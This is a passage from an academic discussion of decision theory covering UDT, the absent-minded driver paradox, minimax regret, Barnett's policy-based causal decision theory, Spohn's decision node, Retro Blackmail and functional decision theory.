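These payoffs don't split into a sum with one term for each number, because what copy 1 gains by choosing A depends on what copy 2 chooses. If copy 1 gives each of copy 2's options a probability of 0.5, A and B both have an expected value of $5, and she has no reason to prefer either. If she is confident that copy 2 will choose A, she should choose B. But copy 2 has the same program and may be just as confident that copy 1 will choose A, in which case they will both choose B and get nothing.

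Dai had discussed a forerunner of this problem eight years earlier in a mailing-list post, *SSA and game theory* (2002). He considered two copies of a person choosing between options, and concluded that he had gone wrong by leaving out game theory. The case needs game theory because the copies' decisions interact, even though both have the same preferences.

The 2010 problem exposed a flaw in the first version of his own theory, UDT1. McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives formal statements of that version and its successor. When a UDT1 program receives an observation X, it considers each act Y that it could return and calculates

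EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E), summed over the possible histories E.

M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the world would have history E if the program returned Y on receiving X. Dai calls M a "mathematical intuition" because it has to estimate what follows logically from the program's returning Y on X, including what follows for any other copies of the program. The observation X tells the program which of its outputs it is choosing. The theory is updateless because the program does not use X to rule out histories in which a copy observes something else.

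Suppose a UDT1 program receives the number 1 and has to work out what its choosing A would imply about the other copy. Choosing A might imply that the other copy also chooses A. By symmetry, choosing B would then imply that the other copy chooses B, so both acts appear to be worth nothing, which is wrong. Alternatively, choosing A might imply that the other copy chooses B, and choosing B that it chooses A. Both acts then appear to be worth $10, and the program has to break the tie, perhaps by taking the first option in alphabetical order, which is A. The other copy, having received the number 2, reasons the same way and also chooses A.

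Dai's solution was to have the program evaluate whole policies. The new version, UDT1.1, calculates

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E), summed over the possible histories E,

for every policy *f* it could follow. It picks the best one, *f\**, and returns the act that *f\** assigns to its observation. In the copies problem, two policies tie for best. Both copies have the same program and break the tie in the same way, so they pick the same policy. If they pick the one in the third row of the table, copy 1 chooses A, copy 2 chooses B, and each gets $10.

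The difficulty can remain even when there is no tie. Suppose the copies get $12 each if copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B, and $10 each if they do the reverse. UDT1.1 finds the single best policy, but an agent who considers one act at a time can still end up with $10. If copy 1 expects copy 2 to choose A, she should choose B, and if copy 2 expects copy 1 to choose B, she should choose A. Each is then making the best choice given what the other does, and only changing both acts would improve the result.

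A UDT1 program can solve the original problem if its mathematical intuition predicts that copy 1 will choose A and copy 2 will choose B, because each copy then does best by acting as predicted. But such an intuition already contains the coordinated policy, and UDT1 has no step for working out that policy. UDT1.1 has such a step, but its solution works only because the copies share their preferences and their program. Two different programs might list the tied policies in a different order and fail to coordinate. Dai considered the case of agents with different preferences unsolved.

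In this example, UDT1 was already updateless, in that it ignored the number when weighing up histories, but it still failed because it chose acts one at a time. So judging options by prior probabilities is not enough, and the agent also has to choose the whole policy. She can do this after she sees the number, as long as the calculation doesn't use it. A UDT1.1 program, for instance, can receive the number, set it aside, work out the best policy, and then look up the act that the policy assigns to that number.

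Once the copies have a good policy, neither has any reason to abandon it. If copy 1 knows that copy 2 will choose B, she gets $10 by choosing A and nothing by choosing B. Newcomb's problem is different, since someone who follows the best policy there could gain by two-boxing if the contents of the box stayed the same. The copies find it hard to identify the best policy by considering single acts, whereas the one-boxer has to explain why she should stick to hers. (The same dependence between observations can affect a single agent, as in a case called the Curious Benefactor, where what she would have done after another observation matters to what she receives.)

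### The absent-minded driver

In the proof, the agent applies her policy to each observation at most once. This isn't the case in Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example. A man in a bar is planning his drive home. The second exit from the highway leads home, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he will spend the night at a motel at the end of the highway, worth 1. He knows that the two intersections will look the same to him and that, when he reaches one, he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

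Since he can't tell the intersections apart, his policy has to assign the same thing to both. If it always tells him to exit, he gets 0, and if it always tells him to continue, he gets 1. He could do better by tossing a coin at each intersection. If he continues with probability *p* each time, he reaches the motel with probability p² and gets home with probability p(1 − p), so from the bar the plan is worth

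p² + 4p(1 − p) = 4p − 3p².

This is greatest when p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Tossing a coin once in the bar to choose between always exiting and always continuing would not help, because he would still never continue at the first intersection and exit at the second. Following earlier work by Isbell, Piccione and Rubinstein prove that randomising at each step can improve on every definite policy only in problems where an agent can meet the same situation twice on one path without knowing it, a condition they call absent-mindedness.

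Suppose the driver has adopted the plan of continuing with probability 2/3 and reaches an intersection. He is certain to reach the first intersection and has a 2/3 chance of reaching the second, so over many trips he would arrive at the first three times for every two arrivals at the second. Piccione and Rubinstein therefore give him a probability of 1 / (1 + 2/3) = 0.6 of being at the first. They note that the formula resembles conditioning but differs from it, because he can make the same observation twice on one drive and the figures in the denominator can add up to more than 1.

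He then reconsiders his plan. If he is at the first intersection, continuing with probability *p* from now on is worth p² + 4p(1 − p). If he is at the second, it is worth p + 4(1 − p). The average is

0.6 × [p² + 4p(1 − p)] + 0.4 × [p + 4(1 − p)].

This comes to 1.6 at p = 2/3 and reaches its maximum, 1.8, at p = 1/3. So he would like to lower his probability of continuing from 2/3 to 1/3, even though his preferences haven't changed and he always knew he would reach an intersection. The conflict also arises if he has no coin. His best plan is then to continue at both intersections, for a payoff of 1. When he reaches an intersection, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either, so exiting seems to be worth 0.5 × 4 = 2. But if he would exit at any intersection, he must be at the first one, where he ought to continue.

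Piccione and Rubinstein describe this as a conflict between two principles. The first is that an agent who has chosen an optimal plan need not check it again unless her information or preferences change. The second is that she should always maximise expected utility given her current beliefs. Ordinarily, both principles lead to the same act.

Aumann, Hart and Perry reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the driver has different things to consider in the bar and on the road, but that this creates no paradox or inconsistency. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) respond to their critics in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*. They say the crucial difference is that, in the analysis by Aumann and colleagues, the driver at an intersection controls only what he does there and takes the rest of his driving as given.

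Suppose he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other intersection. If he is at the first one and continues, he will go on to the motel with probability 2/3 and get home with probability 1/3, which has an expected value of 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2. If he is at the second one and continues, he gets 1.

Continuing here: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6

Exiting here: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6

The two acts are equally good, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. *The Forgetful Passenger*, a short paper on a related example, makes the general point that the decision that is optimal at the planning stage is also optimal at the action stage. With these payoffs, 2/3 is also the only stable probability of continuing. If the driver expected to continue with a lower probability at the other intersection, continuing at this one would be strictly better, and if he expected to continue with a higher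 probability, exiting would be strictly better.

The recommended probability therefore depends on what the driver can change when he reconsiders:

| What the driver chooses | Best probability of continuing |
|---|---|
| In the bar, a rule for both intersections | 2/3 |
| On the road, a rule for both, with his belief fixed at 0.6 | 1/3 |
| On the road, a rule for both, with his belief adjusted to each rule | About 0.53 |
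| On the road, one act, with the other intersection fixed at 2/3 | Any, including 2/3 |

The second row is inconsistent because it lets the driver change his behaviour at both intersections but leaves his belief about where he is as it was under the old rule. The third row corrects this by setting his probability of being at the first intersection to 1 / (1 + p). The answer is still not 2/3, because averaging over arrivals at intersections counts a drive twice if he reaches both. He gets only one payoff per drive, so the right measure of how well he does is the average over drives, which he worked out in the bar. A driver who continues with probability 1/3 gets an average of 1 per drive, compared with 4/3 for one who keeps to the original plan.

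This supports keeping to 2/3, but it leaves open what a person is choosing at an intersection. In their original paper, Piccione and Rubinstein also consider treating the driver as separate selves who choose independently, and show that the optimal plan is then dynamically consistent. They and their critics therefore agree that the plan is stable if he controls one act at a time, but disagree about whether this correctly describes someone whose decisions at both intersections come from the same reasoning.

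Piccione and Rubinstein also mention Isbell's interpretation, in which the decision maker is an organisation. Head office gives the same instruction to agents who act at different points and can't find out what the others have done. The time of the choice is clear, because head office chooses the policy and the agents carry it out. The driver has to be both head office and agent, so it is less clear whether he decides at an intersection or carries out a decision he has already made.

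### Preferences that do not average over observations

The final assumption is that the agent ranks policies by expected utility. Many statisticians don't, because they have no probabilities for the states that matter and don't want to invent them. A common alternative is minimax regret. A rule's regret in a given state is how far its expected result falls short of the best expected result any rule could achieve in that state. The statistician chooses the rule whose largest regret in any state is smallest.

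The umbrella problem shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the walker knows how accurate the forecasts are but has no probability for rain. If it is going to rain, the best policy is always to take the umbrella, for 70, and if it is going to stay dry, the best is always to leave it, for 100. The regrets are:

| Policy | If it will rain | If it will stay dry | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the forecast | 14 | 2 | 14 |
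| Always take the umbrella | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Always leave the umbrella | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Do the opposite of the forecast | 56 | 18 | 56 |

She therefore plans to follow the forecast. In the morning the forecast is dry, and she applies the same criterion. She still can't exclude rain, and she has no prior probability of rain to condition on. Her regret will be 70 if she leaves the umbrella and it rains, but only 20 if she takes it and it stays dry. So she takes the umbrella, contrary to her plan. Letting her decide by coin toss would change the figures but not remove the conflict.

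On Friday the accuracy of the forecast affected her calculation, because it determined how often each policy would leave her without an umbrella in the rain. On Saturday it had no effect. The calculations differ because the criterion uses the worst state for the policy as a whole, which may not be the worst state once she has heard a particular forecast. She can't split the policy's largest regret into one term for each observation, as she could with expected utility.

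Lim and Park observe that a statistician who starts with every possible prior and updates each of them will usually still have every possible probability distribution afterwards, and so will have learned nothing from the data. They don't think updating this way is a sensible way to choose once the data are in. More basically, they argue that minimax regret has no standard account of how to choose after seeing the data, so it isn't obvious what a statistician should compare her original rule with.

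The main example comes from the economist Jörg Stoye. A decision maker has to choose between two treatments after a trial with 1,100 patients, in which a fair coin decides each patient's treatment. Suppose 1,000 patients happen to get treatment 0, which works for 550 of them, and 100 get treatment 1, which works for 99. With success rates of 55% and 99%, nearly everyone would choose treatment 1.

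The minimax-regret rule selects treatment 0. For each treatment, the rule subtracts half the number of patients who received it from the number of successes, then selects the treatment with the larger result. The result is 99 − 50 = 49 for treatment 1 and 550 − 500 = 50 for treatment 0.

Certain prior beliefs would justify this choice. Any minimax-regret rule that comes from an equilibrium between the statistician and an imaginary opponent trying to maximise her regret also maximises expected utility under a prior called a least favourable prior. Lim and Park prove that in this problem every such prior assigns probability 1 to the two success rates differing by one particular amount, which is about 0.023 for 1,100 patients. One of these priors gives equal probability to two possibilities, that treatment 1 works 51.15% of the time and treatment 0 works 48.85% of the time, or the reverse. Successes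 with treatment 1 and failures with treatment 0 support the first possibility, and there are 99 + 450 = 549 of them. The other 551 results support the second, so someone with this prior should choose treatment 0.

But the observed difference in success rates is 0.44, with a standard error of about 0.019, so hardly anyone who had seen the data would still believe the true difference was 0.023. Lim and Park conclude that a decision maker is unlikely to stick to the rule unless something outside her forces her to.

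The example is extreme, since a fair coin would almost never assign 1,000 patients to one treatment and 100 to the other. Lim and Park also ran simulations with 1,000 patients and found a non-negligible probability that the rule selects treatment 0 when a conventional statistical test favours treatment 1, especially when the success rates are close to 0 or 1. Such a disagreement doesn't by itself show which method is at fault, but the beliefs needed to defend the rule in Stoye's example are hard to accept.

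Lim and Park propose a different criterion. The statistician assigns probabilities to the data she might see. For each possible set of data, she specifies which beliefs about the states she would take seriously, for example those that fit within a confidence region (a range of values that the data don't rule out at some chosen level). She evaluates the act she would choose after each set of data by its worst case under those beliefs, then averages the results using her probabilities for the data. As in the ordinary case, this average is a sum with one term for each observation, so she can choose each act separately and the best rule is dynamically consistent. Expected utility with conditioning is the special case in which she has a single prior and updates it.

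The consistency is built into this criterion, so it isn't independent evidence that the criterion is correct. One drawback is that the statistician needs probabilities for her data, though Lim and Park argue that these can be easier to supply than probabilities for the underlying states. An economist who evaluates cash-transfer programmes may have a good idea of the results that such evaluations tend to produce without having a prior over everything that could explain them. Another drawback is that the statistician gives up the guarantee that made minimax regret attractive, which is that no other rule has a smaller maximum regret. If she wants that guarantee, she has a reason to choose her rule before she sees the data and to make sure that she can't change it afterwards.

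## The policy as a physical cause with a date

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor examines the agent on Friday and she chooses on Monday. Her policy can affect his prediction only if it exists in some physical form by Friday. Barnett accepts this and tries to identify that form. His policy-based causal decision theory (PCDT) treats the agent's policy as an event in the causal history of the world, with its own date and effects.

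### Intervening on the policy node

An agent who follows PCDT starts from a causal graph of her situation. The graph must contain a policy node with an arrow to her act, and may also have arrows from that node to other things, such as a prediction. For each available act *a*, she cuts any arrows that lead into the policy node, sets the node to π(D,a), and traces the effects through to the payoff. This gives the expected utility that Barnett's formula assigns to *a*. She then performs the act with the highest expected utility.

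In Newcomb's problem, her policy does not affect whether the predictor is right, so he is right with probability 0.99 whichever policy she chooses. The opaque box is therefore full with probability 0.99 if she sets the policy node to one-boxing and 0.01 if she sets it to two-boxing. The expected payoffs are $990,000 and $11,000, the same as in the evidential calculation. A causal decision theorist can use the same graph and probabilities, but he sets the act node instead, and the act affects only the payoff.

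PCDT and EDT agree here because the policy node in this graph has no incoming arrows. Intervening on a node differs from conditioning on it only in that intervening cuts those arrows. The two theories can still disagree when the agent observes something after the date of her policy, because EDT conditions on the observation and PCDT does not. Without such an observation, they disagree only if something causes the policy and also affects the payoff by another route, as the lesion does in the smoking case. PCDT's recommendation depends heavily on where in the chain of causes the agent places her policy, because she holds everything before the node constant and changes only what follows from it.

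### Spohn's decision node

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, had already argued in a similar way that causal decision theory supports one-boxing. He had been a convinced two-boxer since 1976. Two-boxers usually explain their poor results by saying that the predictor rewards irrationality, but Spohn came to find this explanation self-pitying and wrong.

An ordinary decision graph, he observes, contains the agent's acts and the events around them but leaves out her decision. He adds a node for it. The value of the node is the whole state of mind, made up of beliefs and desires, that ends in an intention to act. But the new node can go in more than one place. In a graph that Spohn takes from the philosopher Ellery Eells, some unknown factor causes both the prediction and the agent's decision, and the decision causes her act. If she knows her own state of mind, her act tells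 her nothing further about the prediction, and she should take both boxes. Spohn suggests that the decision is itself the common cause:

decision → prediction

decision → act

When the graph includes the decision, all the arrows run forward in time, and an agent whose decision affects the prediction should decide to one-box. If the decision is left out, its influence appears as an arrow from the act back to the earlier prediction, which Spohn calls a "shadow arrow". This arrow appears because the decision is a common cause of the act and the prediction, not because the act affects the past.

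Spohn's argument requires the decision to come before the prediction. He develops this point with Gregory Kavka's 1983 toxin puzzle. A scientist offers someone $10,000 if, by midnight, he intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make him sick for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks his intention, and the money depends only on the scan. If he decides at noon, he has no reason to drink, but if he decides before midnight, the decision causes both the scan result and the drinking, and $10,000 is worth a few hours of sickness. Spohn adds that someone who has really decided refuses to reconsider.

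The scientist asks for an early decision, but nobody asks for one in Newcomb's problem, where the agent may first hear about the boxes when she is standing in front of them. Spohn replies that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along and discovers this by deliberating. He compares her commitment to beliefs that people hold without having thought about them, such as that there are no polar bears in Africa. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account. Neal objects that people can reconsider a view after the predictor has filled the boxes and reach a quite different conclusion, which seems right about people. Spohn's reply works better for an agent so rational that her conclusion is never in doubt, but then we must already know that a rational agent would one-box.

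Neal makes an exception for a predictor who simulates the agent's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, the agent can't tell while deliberating whether she is the original or the simulation. Her act may be the one the predictor is watching, so ordinary CDT recommends taking one box, and she doesn't need an earlier policy to explain why.

Barnett believes that his theory is equivalent to Spohn's, except perhaps in cases that turn on observations made after the policy's date. He claims that his own is easier to use. His policy node has one value for each act, so the agent can read off what each policy tells her to do. As he describes Spohn's theory, the earliest decision node has only one value, which is the decision problem itself, and getting from there to an act takes a further rule that Spohn only sketches. (*Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, also arrives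 at one-boxing, by adding non-causal knowledge to a causal graph.)

Barnett's policy node can exist before the agent does, but a decision in Spohn's sense can't, because it is a state of her mind.

### The earliest implementation

Barnett proposes that the policy node stands for the "earliest representative of the physical system that faithfully implements the decision procedure" that the agent uses. For an artificial agent, this is the original source code. It might be a computer file or pseudocode on a napkin, as long as a causal chain connects it to the machine that eventually runs the code. For a human, it is some collection of neurons.

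The word "implements" excludes an answer that Barnett's supervisor, Hilary Greaves, pointed out to him. In a deterministic universe, the initial state settles everything that happens later, including the agent's policy. If the node were the earliest thing that fixes her policy, it would be that initial state. Barnett replies that the initial state neither implements the policy nor represents a future implementation of it, on any satisfactory account of those terms. He also thinks this answer would extend the agent's control too far. She has control over the code she is running on, he says, but not over the researcher who wrote it or anything else that shaped her policy before somebody designed it.

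If he allowed the initial state, his theory would also lose much of what distinguishes it from EDT. The initial state has no causes, so intervening on it would be the same as conditioning on it, and every later event would count as its effect. Susan, the smoker, would have to treat her lesion as depending on her policy. Barnett notes that the difficulty doesn't seem to arise in a universe with real chance, because nothing has to settle the agent's procedure completely before she exists.

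### Retro Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein show that the date of a choice can matter even in ordinary causal decision theory (CDT). In their example, an artificial agent who can rewrite her own program knows that someone will copy her and that she will then play a Prisoner's Dilemma against the copy. Before the copying, CDT recommends a program that cooperates, because the copy will inherit it. After the copying, CDT recommends leaving her program alone and defecting, because changing herself will not change the copy. In general, a CDT agent who can rewrite herself at a certain time will prepare for Newcomb-like problems that begin after that time but not for those that began before it.

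This leaves her exposed to anyone who has her original source code, since he can put her in a problem that began before she could prepare. Soares and Fallenstein call their example Retro Blackmail. Their sums are in millions, but the smaller ones used here are Barnett's. A researcher has the agent's original code and can release a virus that would cost each of them $150. She can stop the virus by paying him $100. He releases it only if he is confident that she will pay. After he gets the code but before he decides, she can modify herself so that she will always refuse. He knows this and allows for it in his prediction.

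Let p be the probability that he releases the virus. A CDT agent thinks p is the same whatever she does, because he is working from code that already exists.

EU(modify herself) = −$150p

EU(stay as she is) = −$100p, since she will pay if he releases the virus

So she stays as she is, the researcher foresees this, and she loses $100. Soares and Fallenstein note that in their version such an agent might pay up to $49 million to avoid the modification if she is certain that her simulated copy will avoid it too.

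Soares, Fallenstein and Barnett agree that the agent would do better to be one who modifies herself, because the researcher would see this in her code and leave her alone. Soares and Fallenstein say that a policy-based form of CDT can't recommend this, because the copy in the researcher's hands is causally disconnected from her from her inception onwards. Barnett says that it can, because the original code is the policy node and a cause of both the copy and her act. Setting the node to "modify" leads the researcher to hold back, which costs her nothing. Setting it to "stay" leads to the virus and a payment of $100. The graph is the same as for Newcomb's problem, with the copy in place of the prediction and the researcher's decision in place of the opaque box.

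Barnett seems right that the main point of disagreement is the date of the policy node. Soares and Fallenstein consider changes to the agent once she exists, whereas Barnett considers a change to the original code that produced her. Both sides are right about the change they consider. Barnett also calls the opposing view incoherent, because its proponents assume that the agent's choice will match her original code but deny that she influences that code by choosing her policy. But causal decision theorists routinely accept that a choice matches some earlier event while denying that the agent influences that event. Their position is incoherent only if one already agrees that the agent is deciding about her original code.

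Barnett's and Spohn's views also differ on this case if Spohn's decision has to be a state of the agent's mind. The original code produced both her mind and the researcher's copy, so a decision in her mind would come too late to affect the copy. Soares and Fallenstein concluded instead that she should consider what her algorithm outputs as a matter of logic, rather than anything physical.

### Twins with different histories

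Barnett thinks the agent should cooperate in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, which has the same payoffs as Newcomb's problem. But he thinks she needs to know how the twins came to reason alike, which the usual story leaves out. He describes two possible histories.

In one example, a professor writes a precise decision algorithm on a whiteboard. Two graduate students, who never make mistakes, each build a machine that runs it. The writing on the whiteboard is the earliest thing that settles how either machine will choose, so it is the policy node for both. If one machine sets the node to cooperation, the other cooperates too. Cooperating is worth $1,000,000 and defecting is worth $1,000.

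In the other history, the professor writes only "Design an agent employing your favourite decision theory". The students don't talk to each other, but they happen to build machines with the same algorithm. The professor's instruction doesn't say how to decide anything, so it can't be the policy node. Each machine's policy node is its own student's design, and the other student's design lies on a separate branch of the graph:

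instruction → first design → first machine's act

instruction → second design → second machine's act

If the first machine supposes that its own design is different, the second machine's design stays the same. Let q be the probability that the second machine cooperates. Cooperating is worth q × $1,000,000 and defecting is worth $1,000 more, so the first machine should defect. The second machine will do the same, and they will get $1,000 each.

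The two pairs could be exactly alike by the time they play, with the same circuits and code and an equally perfect record of agreeing with each other. PCDT's advice to them would still differ because of how they were made years earlier. Functional decision theory, which treats any two systems that compute the same function as linked, would recommend that both pairs cooperate. Barnett accepts that PCDT treats the pairs differently. He says the students in the second history might have preferred different theories, so their machines need not have matched.

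An agent may not know where her design came from. Barnett doesn't discuss this case, but one can extend his formula to it by averaging over the two graphs. Suppose she assigns probability r to the whiteboard algorithm being shared. Cooperating gains her $999,000 if it is shared and costs her $1,000 if it isn't, so she should cooperate whenever r is above 0.001. With these payoffs, the history of her design changes what she should do only if she is nearly certain that the algorithm isn't shared.

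### Three ways to predict a program

The same reasoning applies to predictors. Barnett does not compare the three cases below, and the answers are an inference from his definition. Suppose a designer writes a complete design for an agent, programmers turn it into code, and the agent then faces Newcomb's problem. Three predictors are each right 99% of the time. The first reads a copy of the code, and the second reads the written design. The third has only met the designer, and relies on the fact that people with his tastes in philosophy nearly always design one-boxers, while people with other tastes nearly always design two-boxers. Before deliberating, the agent thinks she is equally likely to be a one-boxer or a two-boxer.

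| What the predictor knows | Is his prediction an effect of the policy node? | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the code | Yes | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| The complete written design | Yes | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| The designer's tastes | No | $500,000 | $501,000 |

The policy node is the written design, because that is the earliest faithful version of the agent's procedure. The code and its copy both come from the design, so the first two predictions change when the agent sets the node. The designer's tastes came before the design, and intervening on the node cuts the arrow from the tastes to the design. The third prediction therefore does not change, and the agent should take both boxes in that case.

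The second row depends on the word "earliest". If the node were the finished code, the design would be one of its causes, and the agent would have no influence over a predictor who had read the design. CDT recommends taking both boxes in all three cases and EDT recommends taking one, because neither theory's recommendation depends on what the predictor looked at. PCDT's does, which is attractive if you think it should matter whether a predictor has examined the agent or only the people who made her. But it also means that an agent can't apply PCDT to a 99% accurate predictor until she finds out how he works.

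### Determining a policy without implementing it

Barnett describes the policy node in two ways. When he rules out the initial state of the universe, he describes the node as the earliest thing that *implements* the agent's procedure. When he discusses the whiteboards, he describes it as the earliest configuration of particles that *completely determines* her policy. Under determinism, these descriptions pick out different things, because the initial state of the universe completely determines every agent's policy but doesn't implement any agent's procedure.

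Neither description quite fits the writing on the whiteboard. Barnett cites David Chalmers's view that a physical system implements a computation if its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. The writing doesn't go through the steps of an algorithm, so on this view it doesn't implement the algorithm. If only running systems counted, each twin would have her own policy node even in the first history, and Barnett would have to tell them both to defect. His word "representative" and his example of the napkin suggest that he means to include written descriptions.

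The writing on the whiteboard completely determines the two machines only because Barnett assumes the students never make mistakes. Suppose instead that each student has a 1% chance of copying it wrongly. The whiteboard still describes the algorithm, and both students copy it correctly about 98% of the time, but it no longer completely determines what either machine does. A strict reader would then move the node from the whiteboard to the separate machines, and the advice would change from cooperating to defecting. It is hard to believe that such a small chance of error should matter so much.

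Barnett's own version of Newcomb's problem raises the same difficulty, because he allows that the psychologist may know of a gene that predetermines the agent's choice. If the node is whatever completely determines her policy, it could be the gene, and PCDT implies that she should refuse the $1,000. But her neurons implement the decision procedure, and the gene only helps to build them. If the node is those neurons, the gene is one of its causes, so the prediction doesn't depend on her policy and PCDT implies that she should accept the money. Barnett, however, presents his theory as a defence of refusing it.

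If written designs count, the policy node can also be older than the agent. Barnett accepts this because the agent runs on the design, but he doesn't extend the node to the design's author, and the two are not always easy to separate. Suppose the professor worked out the whole algorithm in his head and described it to the predictor before writing anything down. If his thoughts count as a representation of the algorithm, the agent's policy node is a state of his brain, which Barnett wanted to keep outside her control. If they don't count, the prediction came before her policy and she should take both boxes.

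### People who change their minds

Source code has a first version, but for human beings Barnett says only that the policy node is some collection of neurons, not which ones or when they first make up the node. He assumes that the agent's probabilities and utilities stay the same over the period in question, and leaves open whether an agent who changes needs more than one policy node. Spohn allows several decision nodes in a graph, so that earlier acts can change what the agent later believes and wants.

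Suppose a philosophy student has been a two-boxer for years. The psychologist examines her on Friday, she reads Barnett's thesis and adopts PCDT on Saturday, and the psychologist offers her the $1,000 on Monday. The earliest state of her brain that implements PCDT dates from Saturday, so it did not cause Friday's prediction. Under PCDT, she should therefore take the money, but a friend who has followed the theory since before Friday should refuse it. If someone adopted PCDT gradually, over a winter of reading and arguing, her present procedure did not begin on any particular day.

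Even if she dates only her response to this one problem, by asking when she first became disposed to refuse the money, the date depends on what she does. If she accepts, her disposition may go back for years, and if she refuses, it may go back only to Saturday. She would therefore have to know her decision before she could draw the graph she needs to make it.

### The lesion and the edge of the policy

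Even when the date is clear, it may not be clear what belongs to the policy. Barnett raises this problem himself, in a footnote on the Smoking Lesion. His graph has the following arrows, along with a node for the luck of having the lesion and escaping cancer:

lesion → policy → act

lesion → cancer

The lesion affects Susan's policy by making smoking more attractive to her. When she intervenes on her policy, she cuts the arrow from the lesion to her policy, so her chance of cancer stays the same and she may as well smoke. This argument works only if the lesion is separate from the policy.

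Suppose that half of all people have the lesion, half of those people get cancer, and nobody else does. Eighty per cent of people with the lesion smoke, compared with twenty per cent of people without it. Susan values smoking at 10 and cancer at −1,000.

| Where the lesion is in the graph | EU(smoke) | EU(abstain) |
|---|---|---|
| A cause of the policy | 10 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 1,000 = −240 | −0.5 × 0.5 × 1,000 = −250 |
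| Part of the policy node | 10 − 0.8 × 0.5 × 1,000 = −390 | −0.2 × 0.5 × 1,000 = −100 |

In the second row, Susan's supposition that she is the kind of person who smokes extends to the lesion, which such people have 80% of the time. This leads her to EDT's recommendation to abstain, which Barnett considers irrational. He thinks it is natural to regard the lesion as an influence on the policy rather than part of it, but concedes that where to draw the line in general looks "worryingly arbitrary".

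His definition makes the line harder to draw than he perhaps realises. A policy in his sense depends on the agent's utilities as well as her decision theory, so the physical system that implements it must include whatever in her brain makes her want to smoke. A lesion that produces this desire is a cause of that system, but if the desire resides in the damaged tissue, the lesion is part of the system. Spohn describes two cases that differ in a similar way. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, he says, a person who has the desire should smoke. If the desire itself causes cancer by some route other than smoking, he says she should not smoke and ought not to have the desire either. The two cases are easy to distinguish on a graph, but it would take detailed neurological evidence to tell which one applies to a given patient.

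Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, models the smoking case with separate variables for the agent's decision theory and her beliefs about the world. In the simplest version, the lesion affects neither. If everyone then followed EDT or CDT exactly, their theories and beliefs would determine whether they smoked, and the lesion could not affect smoking. To have an effect, it must either change people's theories or beliefs or act on people who follow neither theory. Susan may therefore have more reason than most smokers to doubt that the statistics apply to her.

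### Who sets the variable

Sjölander's graph for Newcomb's problem resembles Barnett's. It has one arrow from the agent's decision theory to her act and another to the prediction. The second arrow is there because the predictor might observe things that her theory affects, such as her eye movements or neural activity. But in Sjölander's model the agent sets only her act. An outside policy-maker sets the decision theory, and asks which theory to promote, for example through education or regulation, so that people do as well as possible on average.

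For the policy-maker, which theory is better depends on how strongly people's theories affect the predictions. Let Δ be the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing if everyone follows CDT, minus the same probability if everyone follows EDT. Sjölander assumes that people have accurate models of their situation and that the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box. Under these assumptions, CDT does better on average if Δ is smaller than the ratio of the small prize to the large one, which is 0.001 for $1,000 and $1,000,000.

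If the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever theory the policy-maker promotes, Δ is 0.98. People who follow EDT get $990,000 on average, and people who follow CDT get $11,000. If the predictor uses only age, sex and education, changing people's theories doesn't change his predictions. Δ is then zero, and people who follow CDT get $1,000 more on average. He is in the same position as the predictor who knew only the designer's tastes, and he may stop being accurate once the policy-maker intervenes.

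Sjölander also proposes personal decision theory, which tells each agent to maximise her own expected payoff instead of an average for people in general. He proves that it is the best theory for a policy-maker to promote if people have accurate models and their theories affect their payoffs only through their acts. Newcomb's problem violates the second condition because an agent's theory also affects her payoff through the prediction. Personal decision theory recommends taking both boxes there, as CDT does, but a policy-maker would do better to promote EDT if the predictor is good.

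Barnett's calculation and the policy-maker's therefore use much the same arrows and, with a 99% accurate predictor, give the same figures. Sjölander's model shows that one can accept this and still hold that the agent chooses only her act. To reach PCDT, Barnett also needs the claim that the agent, by deciding on Monday, can do what the policy-maker does from outside.

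## Answers that give the policy no physical date

On Barnett's theory, an agent has to identify the physical thing that counts as her policy, such as a gene, a napkin or a patch of brain. She doesn't have to do this if her policy isn't physical. Decision theorists have given four other answers to when a policy is chosen: outside time, as a fact of logic; at an imagined point before the agent had any evidence; at the start of her decision tree; and at every step she takes. These answers differ mainly in what the agent treats as fixed while she compares policies, which affects whether she takes one box or two.

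### A fact of logic

Two pocket calculators that have no effect on each other give the same answer to 7 × 8 because they compute the same function. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares based functional decision theory (FDT) on this kind of link. An FDT agent regards her deliberation as the computation of a mathematical function that takes her beliefs and desires and returns an act. A twin, or a predictor who simulates her, may compute the same function, so she asks what would happen if the function returned each possible act.

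Barnett gives a simplified formula for the theory. The agent's graph contains a node for the output of her decision function, with arrows to her act and to anything else that depends on that output:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(output = a)) × U(o), summed over the outcomes o.

CDT's formula uses the act instead of the output, and PCDT's uses the physical policy. Yudkowsky and Soares say that whatever lies downstream of the output "subjunctively depends" on it, but they don't define the term strictly. Barnett reconstructs it as three kinds of dependence: one event can depend causally on another, a statement can follow logically from the function's having a certain output, and the agent's physical act depends on the output that produces it. Correlation alone does not count as subjunctive dependence.

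A case called XOR Blackmail shows the difference. An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest psychologist who never makes mistakes finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. He sends the letter only if the house has no termites and she would pay, or if it has termites and she would not. She receives the letter, which explains all this.

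EDT recommends paying, because given the letter and her payment, the house must be sound. An FDT agent notes that the termites don't depend on the output of her function, so she holds them fixed:

| | House has termites | House is sound |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| She would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

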